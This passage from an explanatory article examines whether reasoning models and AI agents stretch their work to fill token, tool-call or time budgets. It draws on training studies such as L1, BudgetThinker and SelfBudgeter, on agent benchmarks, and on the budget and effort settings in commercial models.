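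Some of the extra thinking helped. With the target reward, accuracy rose when the prompt allowed more tokens, which happened in none of the other versions. It was still lower than with the original reward, despite the longer training. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that monitoring length may place an additional load on the model. A simpler explanation is that the scoring weakens the incentive to answer correctly. If correctness and length are worth one point each, a wrong answer of 290 tokens earns as much as a correct answer of 80 tokens.

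This result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that training can produce a model whose output grows with its token budget and stays close to that budget at every level. Someone who tested the model without knowing how it was trained could easily mistake this for Parkinson's law.

### L1 and BudgetThinker

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, applied the same idea to harder mathematics. They started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small open reasoning model, and trained it on 40,000 competition problems. Each prompt ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If n is the number requested and T the number written, the reward for the first version, L1-Exact, is

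reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − T|

Each token of deviation from the requested length lowers the score by 0.0003, so a deviation of about 3,333 tokens cancels out the reward for a correct answer. If the request were for 3,600 tokens, a correct 80-token solution would score −0.06, slightly less than the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly 3,600 tokens.

The second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling. After 700 steps of training on exact lengths, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 steps with

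reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (0.5 + α × (n − T)), with the second factor limited to between 0 and 1

Here α is a small positive constant. A wrong answer gets a reward of zero at any length, which removes the incentive to guess quickly. A correct answer that uses exactly the full budget gets 0.5, and a shorter one gets more, so the model saves tokens when it can still answer correctly.

After training, L1-Exact's average length on mathematics problems was typically within about 3 per cent of the request, whether it was asked for 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens. If the error was within 3 per cent at both ends of that range, the budget response was between 0.97 and 1.03. Individual runs were less accurate, with a root-mean-square error, in which overshoots and undershoots don't cancel, of 18 per cent. Longer training reduced it to 10 per cent.

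Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that L1-Exact spends the same number of tokens on every problem and may waste some on easy ones. Its 4,096-token outputs used words associated with self-correction and checking about twice as often, relative to length, as its 512-token outputs. Some of this checking evidently helped, because accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of output length. Accuracy followed length less closely on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where long reasoning helps less. The model also missed its length targets by more on MMLU, particularly when the targets were large.

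L1-Max matched the accuracy of a similar model trained without length instructions, and often outperformed L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. Commercial developers have also adopted the approach. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver trained a model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward and then about 100 with L1-Max, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

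BudgetThinker's length reward peaks when the output equals the budget, but it counts for much less than length did in the CountDown experiment. Wen and colleagues assign 0.7 of the total reward to correctness and 0.15 each to format and length. The next table applies all of these rewards except the one for format to the earlier example, with a budget of 300 tokens. It assumes that L1-Max uses the same constant as L1-Exact, 0.0003.

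| Reward | Correct in 80 tokens | Correct in 290 tokens | Wrong in 290 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CountDown, cap | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CountDown, target | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L1-Exact | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| L1-Max | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BudgetThinker | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Three of the rewards give the longer correct answer a higher score, but the difference is modest for L1-Exact and BudgetThinker, and both score a short correct answer above a wrong answer of the right length. In L1-Exact, that order reverses when the budget is thousands of tokens too large, as the example with 3,600 tokens showed. BudgetThinker measures the shortfall as a share of the budget, so the extra reward for padding can never exceed 0.15.

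Wen and colleagues measured how much of the token budget three 1.5-billion-parameter models used on MATH-500, counting only runs that finished within the budget. They report that BudgetThinker used essentially all of its budget without significant overruns. The model trained with ThinkPrune, an earlier method by Hou and colleagues, often stopped well before the limit. ThinkPrune aims to shorten reasoning and gives the model no updates on its budget as it reasons. The original model had no training on budgets and followed them poorly.

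Wen and colleagues count BudgetThinker's high utilization as a strength, since a model that stops too soon may fail on hard problems. That is reasonable for problems that need the tokens, but the fully trained model's accuracy rose only from 81.6 per cent with a budget of 2,000 tokens to 85.8 per cent with 6,000. If it filled both budgets, most of the additional thinking must have gone to problems that it could already solve with 2,000 tokens or still could not solve with 6,000.

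BudgetThinker's first training stage was meant to prevent padding, but the second rewarded using the full token budget. The model used a large share of its budget, which suggests that the second stage's reward had the stronger influence.

### Ceilings and budgets the model sets itself

A better test of Parkinson's law is whether a trained model fills a ceiling, rather than whether it hits a target. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) reproduced L1-Max with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and gave it the same ceiling of 3,600 tokens on three sets of problems. They also tested their own method, in which the model sets its own budget. The table shows the average length in tokens.

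| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2,865 | 5,327 | 14,444 |
| L1-Max, ceiling of 3,600 | 572 | 1,753 | 5,214 |
| SelfBudgeter | 1,232 | 2,327 | 4,288 |

L1-Max used 16 per cent of its token budget on the grade-school problems, 49 per cent on MATH-500 and 145 per cent on AIME. Its average length increased ninefold from the easiest set to the hardest, compared with fivefold for the original model. Parkinson's law predicts little difference between the sets, because they all had the same budget. The increase fits the difficulty account, and the reward helps to explain it, since shortening the reasoning raises the reward on easy problems but usually not on hard ones. We can't calculate how length responds to budget from only one ceiling, and loops may have inflated the AIME average. Still, L1-Max clearly doesn't expand its work to fill the budget, since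 it left 84 per cent unused on the easy problems.

SelfBudgeter writes a token budget before it starts its solution. During training, the reward penalizes a budget larger than the length of the original model's correct answer to the same question. If the original model got the question wrong, no budget is penalized. The reward also requires the solution to stay within a set percentage of the chosen budget. Within that range, correct answers get the most reward at the short end, and wrong answers at the long end, to encourage further work on unsolved problems.

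Li and colleagues report that the method shortened responses on all three sets. Accuracy rose from 73.1 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 74.9 to 78.5 on MATH-500, but fell from 22.2 to 21.1 on AIME 2025. The model chooses its budget after reading the question, so using most of that budget would not be evidence for or against Parkinson's law. A user can also set the budget; the software then fills in the number and the model writes its solution to match. Measuring response length on the same questions at several user-set budgets would be a proper test of the law.

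### Changing the limit during training

The budgets discussed so far vary from one prompt to the next, but a model's responses might also grow longer over the course of training if developers raise the cap on its practice attempts. The model wouldn't need to be shown the cap, because the cap affects which attempts earn a reward. An attempt that needs 12,000 tokens earns nothing under a cap of 8,000, but it can succeed if the cap rises to 24,000, and training can then make similar attempts more likely.

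DeepScaleR's training used a limit of 24,000 tokens, but we can't tell from the model's final response length alone how much the limit contributed to it. We would need the average length before and after each increase in the limit, and even that comparison could mislead in two ways. First, a higher limit raises the recorded average simply because fewer responses are cut off. Researchers can avoid this by testing every version of the model under the same high limit. Second, hard problems may require the additional tokens. Longer responses on problems that the model could solve only after the increase would support this explanation. Only growth on problems that it already solved under the old limit, with no gain in accuracy, would resemble Parkinson's law.

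The best figures here come from lowering the token budget during training. Wen and colleagues trained BudgetThinker in stages, with budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and finally 2,000 tokens. After each stage, they measured how many runs finished on their own within a given budget.

| Training budgets so far | Finished within 2,000 | Finished within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 62.8% | 93.8% |
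| 6,000 to 3,000 | 66.4% | 95.4% |
| 6,000 to 2,000 | 86.8% | 98.6% |

The second column could simply mean that the model got better at following small budgets as it trained with them. The third column shows that fewer and fewer runs exceeded a budget of 10,000 tokens, even though no training stage used that budget and the test conditions for it stayed the same. Training with small budgets evidently also reduced the number of very long runs under a large one. Accuracy at 10,000 tokens rose slightly, from 84.6 per cent after the first stage to 85.2 after the last, so the longest runs had contributed little to it.

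This suggests that the token limits used in training still affect how long a model thinks, even when the user allows far more. Raising the training limit wouldn't necessarily lengthen the thinking again, because it only removes the penalty that a lower limit places on long attempts. Training would then favor longer attempts only if they succeed more often or the algorithm has a length bias.

### Signs of a planned length

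If training teaches a model habits about how long to think, those habits may leave traces inside the model before it starts thinking. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such traces in open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all either trained on R1's outputs or part of Alibaba's QwQ series. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, just after it had read the question and before it wrote its first thinking token. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how many thinking tokens would follow.

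On MATH problems not used to fit the probe, its predicted lengths had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual lengths across a range of models. In one model the correlation was 0.84, so the probe accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71).

A probe can detect information in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether the model uses it, Sheng and colleagues averaged the activations for problems at each of the five difficulty levels, then subtracted the average for the easiest level from the other four. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the additional tokens the model wrote. The researchers then added a small multiple of this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, as the model ran.

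Subtracting the direction shortened the thinking and adding it had the opposite effect, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The intervention worked largely by changing the probability of the end-of-thinking marker, which subtraction raised and addition lowered.

Shorter thinking generally lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems, while moderately longer thinking raised it by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On the easiest MATH problems and on MMLU, however, the researchers could remove many thinking tokens without harming performance.

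These results count against the idea that a model needs a token budget to determine how long it thinks, because the prompts stated no budget, yet much of the length was predictable from the question alone. They fit the difficulty account well, because the same internal direction is associated with both harder problems and longer thinking. They also fit a learned habit, since training data that pair harder problems with longer solutions could produce the same signal. The results on easy questions favour some role for habit, because the models planned more thinking than they needed.

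Sheng and colleagues worked mainly with models built on Alibaba's Qwen series, and they did not vary a stated budget. Researchers could use their method to do so, by putting budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens in the prompt and checking whether the predicted length changes before the model writes anything. The prediction should change a lot for a model such as L1-Exact. If it hardly changed for an ordinary reasoning model, that would suggest that the stated budget never influences the model's plan.

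A model also seems to have some internal record of how much it has written. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how language models follow length instructions, used probes at the first and last tokens of a response. Information about the length so far was present from the second layer on, while information about the eventual length appeared mainly in the deeper layers, from around the tenth. This supports the earlier suggestion that models can keep a rough count of their tokens but learn to use it only if training rewards them for keeping to a length.

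## Agents with token, tool-call and time budgets

Most of the experiments so far measured the length of a model's answer to a single question. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns. At each turn, the model either calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, or marks the task as finished. The software around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the earlier text and sends all of it back to the model.

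Parkinson's law might seem more likely to hold for agents, because their work often has no natural end. A model that has solved an equation has little left to do, but an agent can always run another search or test its program again, and it usually decides for itself when the work is good enough. The law is also harder to test for agents, because tool results use up part of the token budget even though the model did not write them, and in open-ended work a longer run may produce a better result.

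### What an agent's budget counts

The model rereads the whole text at every turn, so input tokens grow much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds a tokens, the total read over n turns is

a + 2a + 3a + … + na = a × n(n + 1) / 2

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model processes the whole history again every turn, the total is 110,000 tokens over 10 turns and 10.1 million over 100. Providers usually cache text the model has already processed and charge much less for reading it again.

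*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes a run in which an agent spent 80 minutes building a simulated power converter. The agent read 13.95 million tokens, 96.6 per cent of them from the cache, and wrote 102,300.

Li and colleagues count only output tokens, so this run used 102,300 tokens of its budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) counts each output token twice, each new input token once and each cached input token as a tenth of a token, so the same run would have used about 2.0 million. Anthropic's task budgets also include tool results. We therefore can't compare utilization across agent studies unless their budgets count the same things.

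### Token use in coding agents

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents use when nobody varies their budget. The study ran eight models four times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent must fix a real reported fault in a software project.

Human experts had estimated how long each fault would take a professional developer to fix. Agents tended to use more tokens on faults with longer estimates, but the Kendall correlation was only 0.32, where 0 means no relation between the two rankings and 1 means full agreement. Of the faults rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent took more tokens than the average fault rated at over an hour. Difficulty for people therefore explains some of the variation in token use, as it did for single questions, but much remains unexplained.

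Some of the remaining variation in token use comes from the models themselves. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly in token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and on the 100 that none of them solved, so the models that used more tokens weren't simply attempting harder tasks.

Models generally used more tokens on the tasks that none of them solved. The increase was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring and rereading files because they can't reliably recognize an unsolvable task.

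Token use also varied between attempts by the same model at the same task. The longest of the four attempts used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. Accuracy rose slightly from the shortest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the longer attempts, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. This repetition looks wasteful, but we can't conclude from the comparison that the extra tokens did harm, because failing attempts tend to run long anyway, as they do on single questions.

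### Whether agents can foresee their costs

An agent that misjudges how much work remains may exhaust its budget without any tendency to fill it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this kind of foresight in GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets
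- Search-R1, a set of questions that require several searches
- SWE-bench, the collection of software faults from which SWE-bench Verified comes
- Warehouse, a simulation of 24 weeks of purchasing and stock decisions that use up money, time and storage space

The method, which Lin and colleagues call rollout-replay, has three steps:

1. The agent does the task without a budget constraint, and the researchers record the run.
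2. For each turn except the last, they replay the run up to that point, add a summary of what the agent has used so far, and ask the same model how much more it will need. The model gives a range or declares the task impossible.
3. They compare each estimate with what the recorded run went on to use and with its outcome.

Asking the model for a prediction during the original run would have used tokens and so changed the token use it was trying to predict. Lin and colleagues also set a token limit for each task, such as 2,500 for Sokoban, and count a run that exceeds it as a failure.

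They score the ranges only on successful runs. If R is the amount the run still had to use, the score is

score = 1 − (width of the range / R)

when the range contains R, with a minimum of zero, and zero when it doesn't. With 1,000 tokens remaining, an estimate of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. An estimate of 500 to 900 misses and scores zero, and so does an estimate of 0 to 2,000, which is too wide to be useful.

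The share of estimated ranges that contained the true amount varied from zero, for Qwen3 on Search-R1, to 50.2 per cent, for Gemini on Warehouse. Models that were good at a task did not always estimate well. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks on SWE-bench, at 71.9 per cent, but only 30.3 per cent of its ranges contained the true amount. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8 per cent of the tasks, and 44.3 per cent of its ranges contained the true amount. Overall, the correlation between task success and estimation was about 0.35.

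When the estimates missed, they were usually too low. This held for all 20 combinations of model and environment and at every stage of the runs, and weaker models' estimates were more optimistic. Bai and colleagues asked coding agents to predict their token use before starting, and those predictions were also consistently too low. Their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

Models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

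Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if software stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. The table gives false alarms, where the model wrongly declared a task impossible, as a share of its estimates during successful runs.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
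| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The policy would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings of up to 64 per cent are compatible with late recognition of failure because one alarm is enough to stop a run. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm at each turn, independently of the other turns, 67 per cent of failing runs (1 − 0.8⁵) would stop within five turns, even though the model judged the task feasible four times out of five.

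The savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench and almost zero on Search-R1, where runs are short. The researchers made half of the Warehouse goals impossible to reach, and an ordinary workload might contain fewer such tasks. In practice, asking for an estimate at every turn would also use some of the tokens saved.

Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on example estimates from Sokoban, which raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Its estimated ranges improved less, containing the true amount 10.5 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after further reinforcement learning. In other tests, models trained on one kind of task kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score on another, so what they learn about resource use seems largely specific to the task.

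The recorded agents had no budget to react to, so BAGEN doesn't show whether a larger one would have made them use more. It also offers another explanation for exhausted budgets. An agent that always expects to finish soon may keep working on a task it can't do until it reaches the limit, however large, as a looping run would.

### Larger tool-call allowances

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, varied how many tool calls agents could make. The agents worked on questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching, with separate limits on searches and page visits. They visited few pages, so the table shows only the searches.

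| Model | Searches allowed | Mean searches used | Utilization | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 7.87 | 79% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 46% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 28% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 76% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 58% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 30% | 2.6% |

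The budget response for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 0.51 between limits of 10 and 30, but only 0.03 between 30 and 100. For Flash, it falls from 0.47 to 0.05 once the limit passes 50.

Truncation can explain even the early increases. Raising Flash's limit from 30 to 50 can add at most 20 searches to a run, and only to the 42.8 per cent of runs that had reached 30, so the average can rise by at most 8.6 searches. The 14.2 per cent of runs that reached the new limit must each have gained all 20, so the average must rise by at least 2.8. The actual increase was 6.1, which is within this range.

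Liu and colleagues describe this agent as "unaware of unused resources". If it couldn't see its allowance, the unused searches are no evidence against Parkinson's law. The more relevant results come from a second version of the agent with a Budget Tracker. The tracker first gives the agent advice on how to use its tools at different levels of remaining budget. After each tool result, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain, with an instruction to make the best use of those left.

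The agents with the tracker were slightly more accurate at the same limit. On BrowseComp with 100 calls allowed per tool, accuracy rose from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2 to 14.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy with the tracker kept rising at larger limits, where the plain agent's accuracy had levelled off.

They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, this time with a single limit on all tool calls.

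| Calls allowed | Calls used, no tracker | Calls used, tracker | Success, no tracker | Success, tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.29 | 5.38 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| 30 | 6.59 | 6.66 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 59.0% | 63.2% |

With the tracker, the budget response was 0.15 over the whole range and 0.05 between 30 and 50 calls. The agent used fewer calls when fewer were available, but with 50 available it left 86 per cent of them unused. This counts against Parkinson's law, especially as the tracker encouraged the agent to make good use of its budget. But a customer's request has a fairly clear end, so the work may have had little room to expand.

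The limits were much tighter on SWE-bench Verified. With 50 calls allowed, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 46.0 without the tracker and 45.7 with it, but the share of faults it fixed rose from 36.8 to 55.4 per cent. The tracker seems to have changed how the agent used its calls more than how many it made, probably because an agent that can see the limit approaching submits its fix in time.

Raising the limit from 50 to 70 calls increased average use to 53.6 calls without the tracker and 55.1 with it, for responses of 0.45 and 0.56 respectively. Average use was close to the limit in every case, so truncation probably explains much of both increases. Testing limits of several hundred calls would be more informative.

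Liu and colleagues also adapted budget forcing to agents. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the software prompted it to wait because it still had tool budget left, and to search further before concluding. This continued until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. The plain agent's accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. Agents could still stop searching before the budget ran out, despite repeated reminders that some was left.

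### When the token budget ends the run

Sonthalia and colleagues gave agents much larger jobs with a budget of 5 million tokens, counted by the weighting described earlier, and 10 hours. The three jobs were to extract details from 4.77 million product listings, judge how well 2.62 million products matched shoppers' searches, and detect AI-written text among 5.62 million documents. Asking a large model about every item would have far exceeded the budget, so the agents had to build something that used less of it, such as a program or a small trained model. They could check the remaining tokens and time at any point, and the prompt included a warning that the software would stop the run when either ran out.

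Ten models attempted each job twice, making 60 runs. Twenty-one runs stopped when they reached the token budget, eight of them without producing the required output. The agents ended the other 39 themselves. One run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ended with about 4.95 million tokens left because the agent had seen the first 49 lines of a file and concluded that the job had only 49 items.

The same model could also use very different numbers of tokens on the same job. Claude Sonnet 5 used 4.68 million tokens in one attempt at the product listings and 1.00 million in the other, whereas Parkinson's law predicts heavy use in both. Both results were poor because of the same decision to rely on a small model without training it.

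Full use of the budget isn't good evidence for Parkinson's law here either. Agents had good reason to spend their tokens, because labelling more examples can often improve results and the benchmark gives no credit for unused tokens. Some agents also lost track of their token use. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it needed to watch the budget, then launched a script that sent thousands of samples to the model one after another. Being able to look up its balance didn't limit the script once it was running, and the budget soon ran out.

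Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had gone over budget, with the budget still stated but no longer enforced. Some results improved greatly. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with the repeats included, 47 of the 60 runs still scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering items one at a time, compared with 48 originally. We would also expect part of the improvement from a second attempt alone, since the researchers repeated only the runs that had gone over budget, some of which had delivered nothing.

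Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the stated number or the enforced limit matters. Their main agent used Flash-Next, an open model running on a small local computer, and built converter models from written specifications. With a budget of 115,000 output tokens, it succeeded in 1 of 48 runs and submitted the empty starting template in 26. With 230,000 tokens, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs.

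In a control test on two of the tasks, the prompt still gave the budget as 115,000 tokens, but the software allowed 230,000. The agent succeeded in all four runs, compared with one of eight when the actual limit was also 115,000. The sample is very small, but a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (P = 0.013). If the agent had planned its work to fit the budget in the prompt, doubling the actual limit should have made little difference. None of these four runs used all 230,000 tokens either, and one used 102,300, or 44 per cent.

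A running count of tokens may influence an agent more than a budget stated once at the start. In another test on two construction tasks, the software added the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result.

| Outcome | Without the count | With the count |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 14 of 24 | 12 of 16 |
| Runs stopped at the limit | 10 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Stopped with a working model already saved | 4 of 24 | 0 of 16 |

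The difference in success was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). The drop in runs stopped at the limit has stronger support but could also be chance (P ≈ 0.08 in a simple exact test on these numbers). If the drop is real, the count helped the agent to finish in time, which is the opposite of expanding the work to fill the budget.

OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, running in the cloud, succeeded in all 12 of its construction runs and used between 12 and 49 per cent of the 115,000-token budget. That budget was more than twice what gpt-6.1-sol needed but far too small for the local model, whose high utilization mainly reflects how much work it had to do to solve the task.

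### A three-hour limit

The same study included 13 tasks in simulated power networks with a three-hour limit and no token budget. The cloud model took between 11 and 178 minutes, with a median of 78. The local model's first attempts took between 94 and 180 minutes, with a median of 151, or 84 per cent of the time allowed.

The local model wrote about four times as many tokens as the cloud model on the median task, and it wrote them more slowly, so a long run doesn't show that it stretched its work to fill the three hours. Every task had the same limit, so we can't calculate how the time used changes with the budget.

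One task does resemble the postcard in Parkinson's essay. The agent had to locate a fault on a long power line. On its first attempt, it found the exact position in 94 minutes. On its second, it reached the same result in 177 minutes. It spent the extra time on a longer calibration and more checks, and submitted with two and a half minutes left. But Li and colleagues point out that a model has no access to the elapsed time unless the software reports it, so the close finish may have been a coincidence. On ten of the 13 tasks, the time changed by less than 10 per cent between attempts. Repeating the tasks with a six-hour limit and a visible clock would show whether the work expands.

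### What longer runs can achieve

A long run may be worthwhile even when it uses the whole budget. Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate search agent, BATS, which checks each proposed answer and can start again with whatever budget remains. It got 18.7 per cent of BrowseComp questions right when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6 per cent when the software kept it working until the budget ran out and then chose the best answer. In this case the software made the agent use the full budget, but the additional searches clearly helped.

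A larger budget can even reduce the total number of tokens needed. If a user repeats a task until it succeeds, failed runs add to the cost. With p the chance of success, Li and colleagues give the expected cost of one solved task as

cost per solved task = cost of a successful run + ((1 − p) / p) × cost of a failed run

With a limit of 115,000 tokens, the local model's success rate was 1/48, so it failed 47 times for each success. Those failures used up to 115,000 output tokens each, or about 5.4 million per solved task. With a limit of 230,000 tokens, the model succeeded about half the time and used only about 400,000 output tokens per solved task.

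More tokens do not always bring such gains. On six other converter tasks, Li and colleagues ran the cloud model at a low and a high effort setting. It wrote 2.2 times as many tokens at the high setting but succeeded in 6 of 12 runs at each setting.

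## Budget and effort settings in commercial models

The companies that sell reasoning models know more than outside researchers about how their models respond to budgets, because they train the models and can see how customers use them. Their documentation makes many claims but gives few measurements, so we should treat those claims as testimony. On some points, such as whether a model can read a setting, there is little other evidence.

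| Setting | Form | Can the model read it? | Does software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic thinking budget (older models) | Number of tokens | Yes | No |
| Anthropic task budget | Number of tokens | Yes, as a countdown | No |
| Anthropic effort | Level | Yes | No |
| Anthropic output limit | Number of tokens | Apparently not | Yes |
| OpenAI effort | Level | Probably | No |
| OpenAI output limit | Number of tokens | Apparently not | Yes |

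Testing Parkinson's law requires a generous token budget that the model can see, and only Anthropic's two budgets clearly meet this requirement. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also have a numerical thinking budget, but it is unclear whether the models can see it.

The two output limits seem to be hidden caps, meaning the model cannot see them. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the thinking configuration and the effort level as settings that become part of the prompt, but not the output limit. OpenAI warns that a response can reach its limit before any visible text appears, so the customer pays for thinking but gets no answer. It recommends initially leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens. A model that could read the limit would have reason to stop thinking in time, but it might not do so, since DeepSeek-R1 largely ignores a number it can read.

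### Anthropic's thinking budget

In 2025, Anthropic described the thinking budget as a maximum that Claude might not use up, especially above 32,000 tokens. This implies that the length of Claude's thinking did not grow in proportion to very large budgets.

By September 2026, Anthropic called the budget a target and noted that Claude may stop well before reaching it. The 2025 page had described the budget as a ceiling and, further down, as a target. Neither word fits well, because a model aiming for a target wouldn't regularly stop far short of it, and software would normally enforce a ceiling. The description is closest to a loose ceiling, which the model usually stays under but can exceed.

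Anthropic says its software writes the budget into the prompt, and customers can partly check this through prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of the start of a conversation if that text hasn't changed. In Anthropic's example, the second request in a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reused 1,370 stored tokens. The third request changed the thinking budget from 4,000 tokens to 8,000, and the service had to process all 1,370 again. This is consistent with the budget being in the prompt but doesn't prove it, since a provider could also discard stored work whenever a setting changes.

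Claude used little of its budget in the same example. Counting thinking and answer together, it wrote 700 and 874 tokens with a budget of 4,000, and 619 with a budget of 8,000, which is at most 22 per cent of the smaller budget and 8 per cent of the larger one. These were successive requests in one conversation, so the task wasn't fixed and we can't calculate how token use changes with the budget. Still, a model that tended to fill its budget would have written far more.

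Anthropic suggests that larger token budgets allow more thorough reasoning, with diminishing returns. It recommends starting near the minimum of 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones.

Most current Claude models no longer accept a thinking budget. Anthropic has deprecated it for Claude 4.6, and a request that sets one on Claude 4.7 or a later numbered model returns an error. These models use adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether and how long to think on each request, and may answer an easy question without thinking. With a fixed budget, Claude thought on every request. Anthropic tells customers to influence the amount of thinking by changing the effort level or asking in the prompt.

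This change removes a convenient way to test Parkinson's law on single questions. Researchers can still put a number in the prompt themselves, but they can't know whether Anthropic trained the model to respond to numbers in that form.

### Task budgets

In mid-2026, Anthropic offered task budgets, the countdowns described earlier, as a test feature on Claude Opus 4.7 and three newer models. The customer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and only the model receives the count of tokens left. Earlier text that the customer's software resends doesn't count towards the total.

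Anthropic uses an invented security review with a budget of 100,000 tokens to show what counts towards the budget. In the example, Claude uses 5,000 tokens in the first turn, 6,800 in the second and 7,200 in the third, for a total of 19,000. Because the figures are invented, they are not evidence of how much of its budget Claude uses in practice.

Claude may exceed the budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. The enforced output limit applies to each request separately, so it doesn't cap the whole task either.

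If a token budget is far too small, Claude may refuse the task, attempt a much smaller version or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic gives the example of 20,000 tokens for a programming task that would take several hours. Claude must therefore have some ability to compare a budget with the work required, at least when the shortfall is this large. In BAGEN, models usually underestimated how many tokens they still needed, so they might not notice a budget that is only somewhat too small.

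Another warning suggests that Claude responds to the number it is given, even if that number is wrong. Customers can set the remaining budget themselves, for example after their software has summarized a long conversation. If they mistakenly reduce it while resending the full history, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes earlier than necessary. The local agent in the power-electronics experiments behaved differently, succeeding in all four runs in which the software allowed twice the stated budget. Anthropic may have trained Claude to follow its countdown, but it doesn't mention such training on the page.

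All of these effects involve small or shrinking budgets. Parkinson's law predicts that Claude would do more work when given a large budget, but Anthropic doesn't mention this happening. Following its advice on choosing a budget would produce the data needed to test the prediction. Anthropic recommends running a sample of tasks without a budget, recording the tokens used for each, and starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of those totals.

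Suppose that a typical task takes 60,000 tokens, that 99 per cent of tasks take fewer than 300,000, and that every task is given a budget of 300,000. If Parkinson's law applies, the typical task will grow well beyond 60,000 tokens. If Claude treats the budget as a ceiling, the typical task should stay about the same length and only the longest ones should shrink. Customers who follow the advice could check by comparing token use before and after, excluding tool results, which the model doesn't write. Anthropic must have similar data but gives none on the page.

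### Effort levels

Effort levels are now the main control over thinking in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. At higher levels, Claude may also make more tool calls, explain its plan first and write more detailed summaries. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from none to max, depending on the model.

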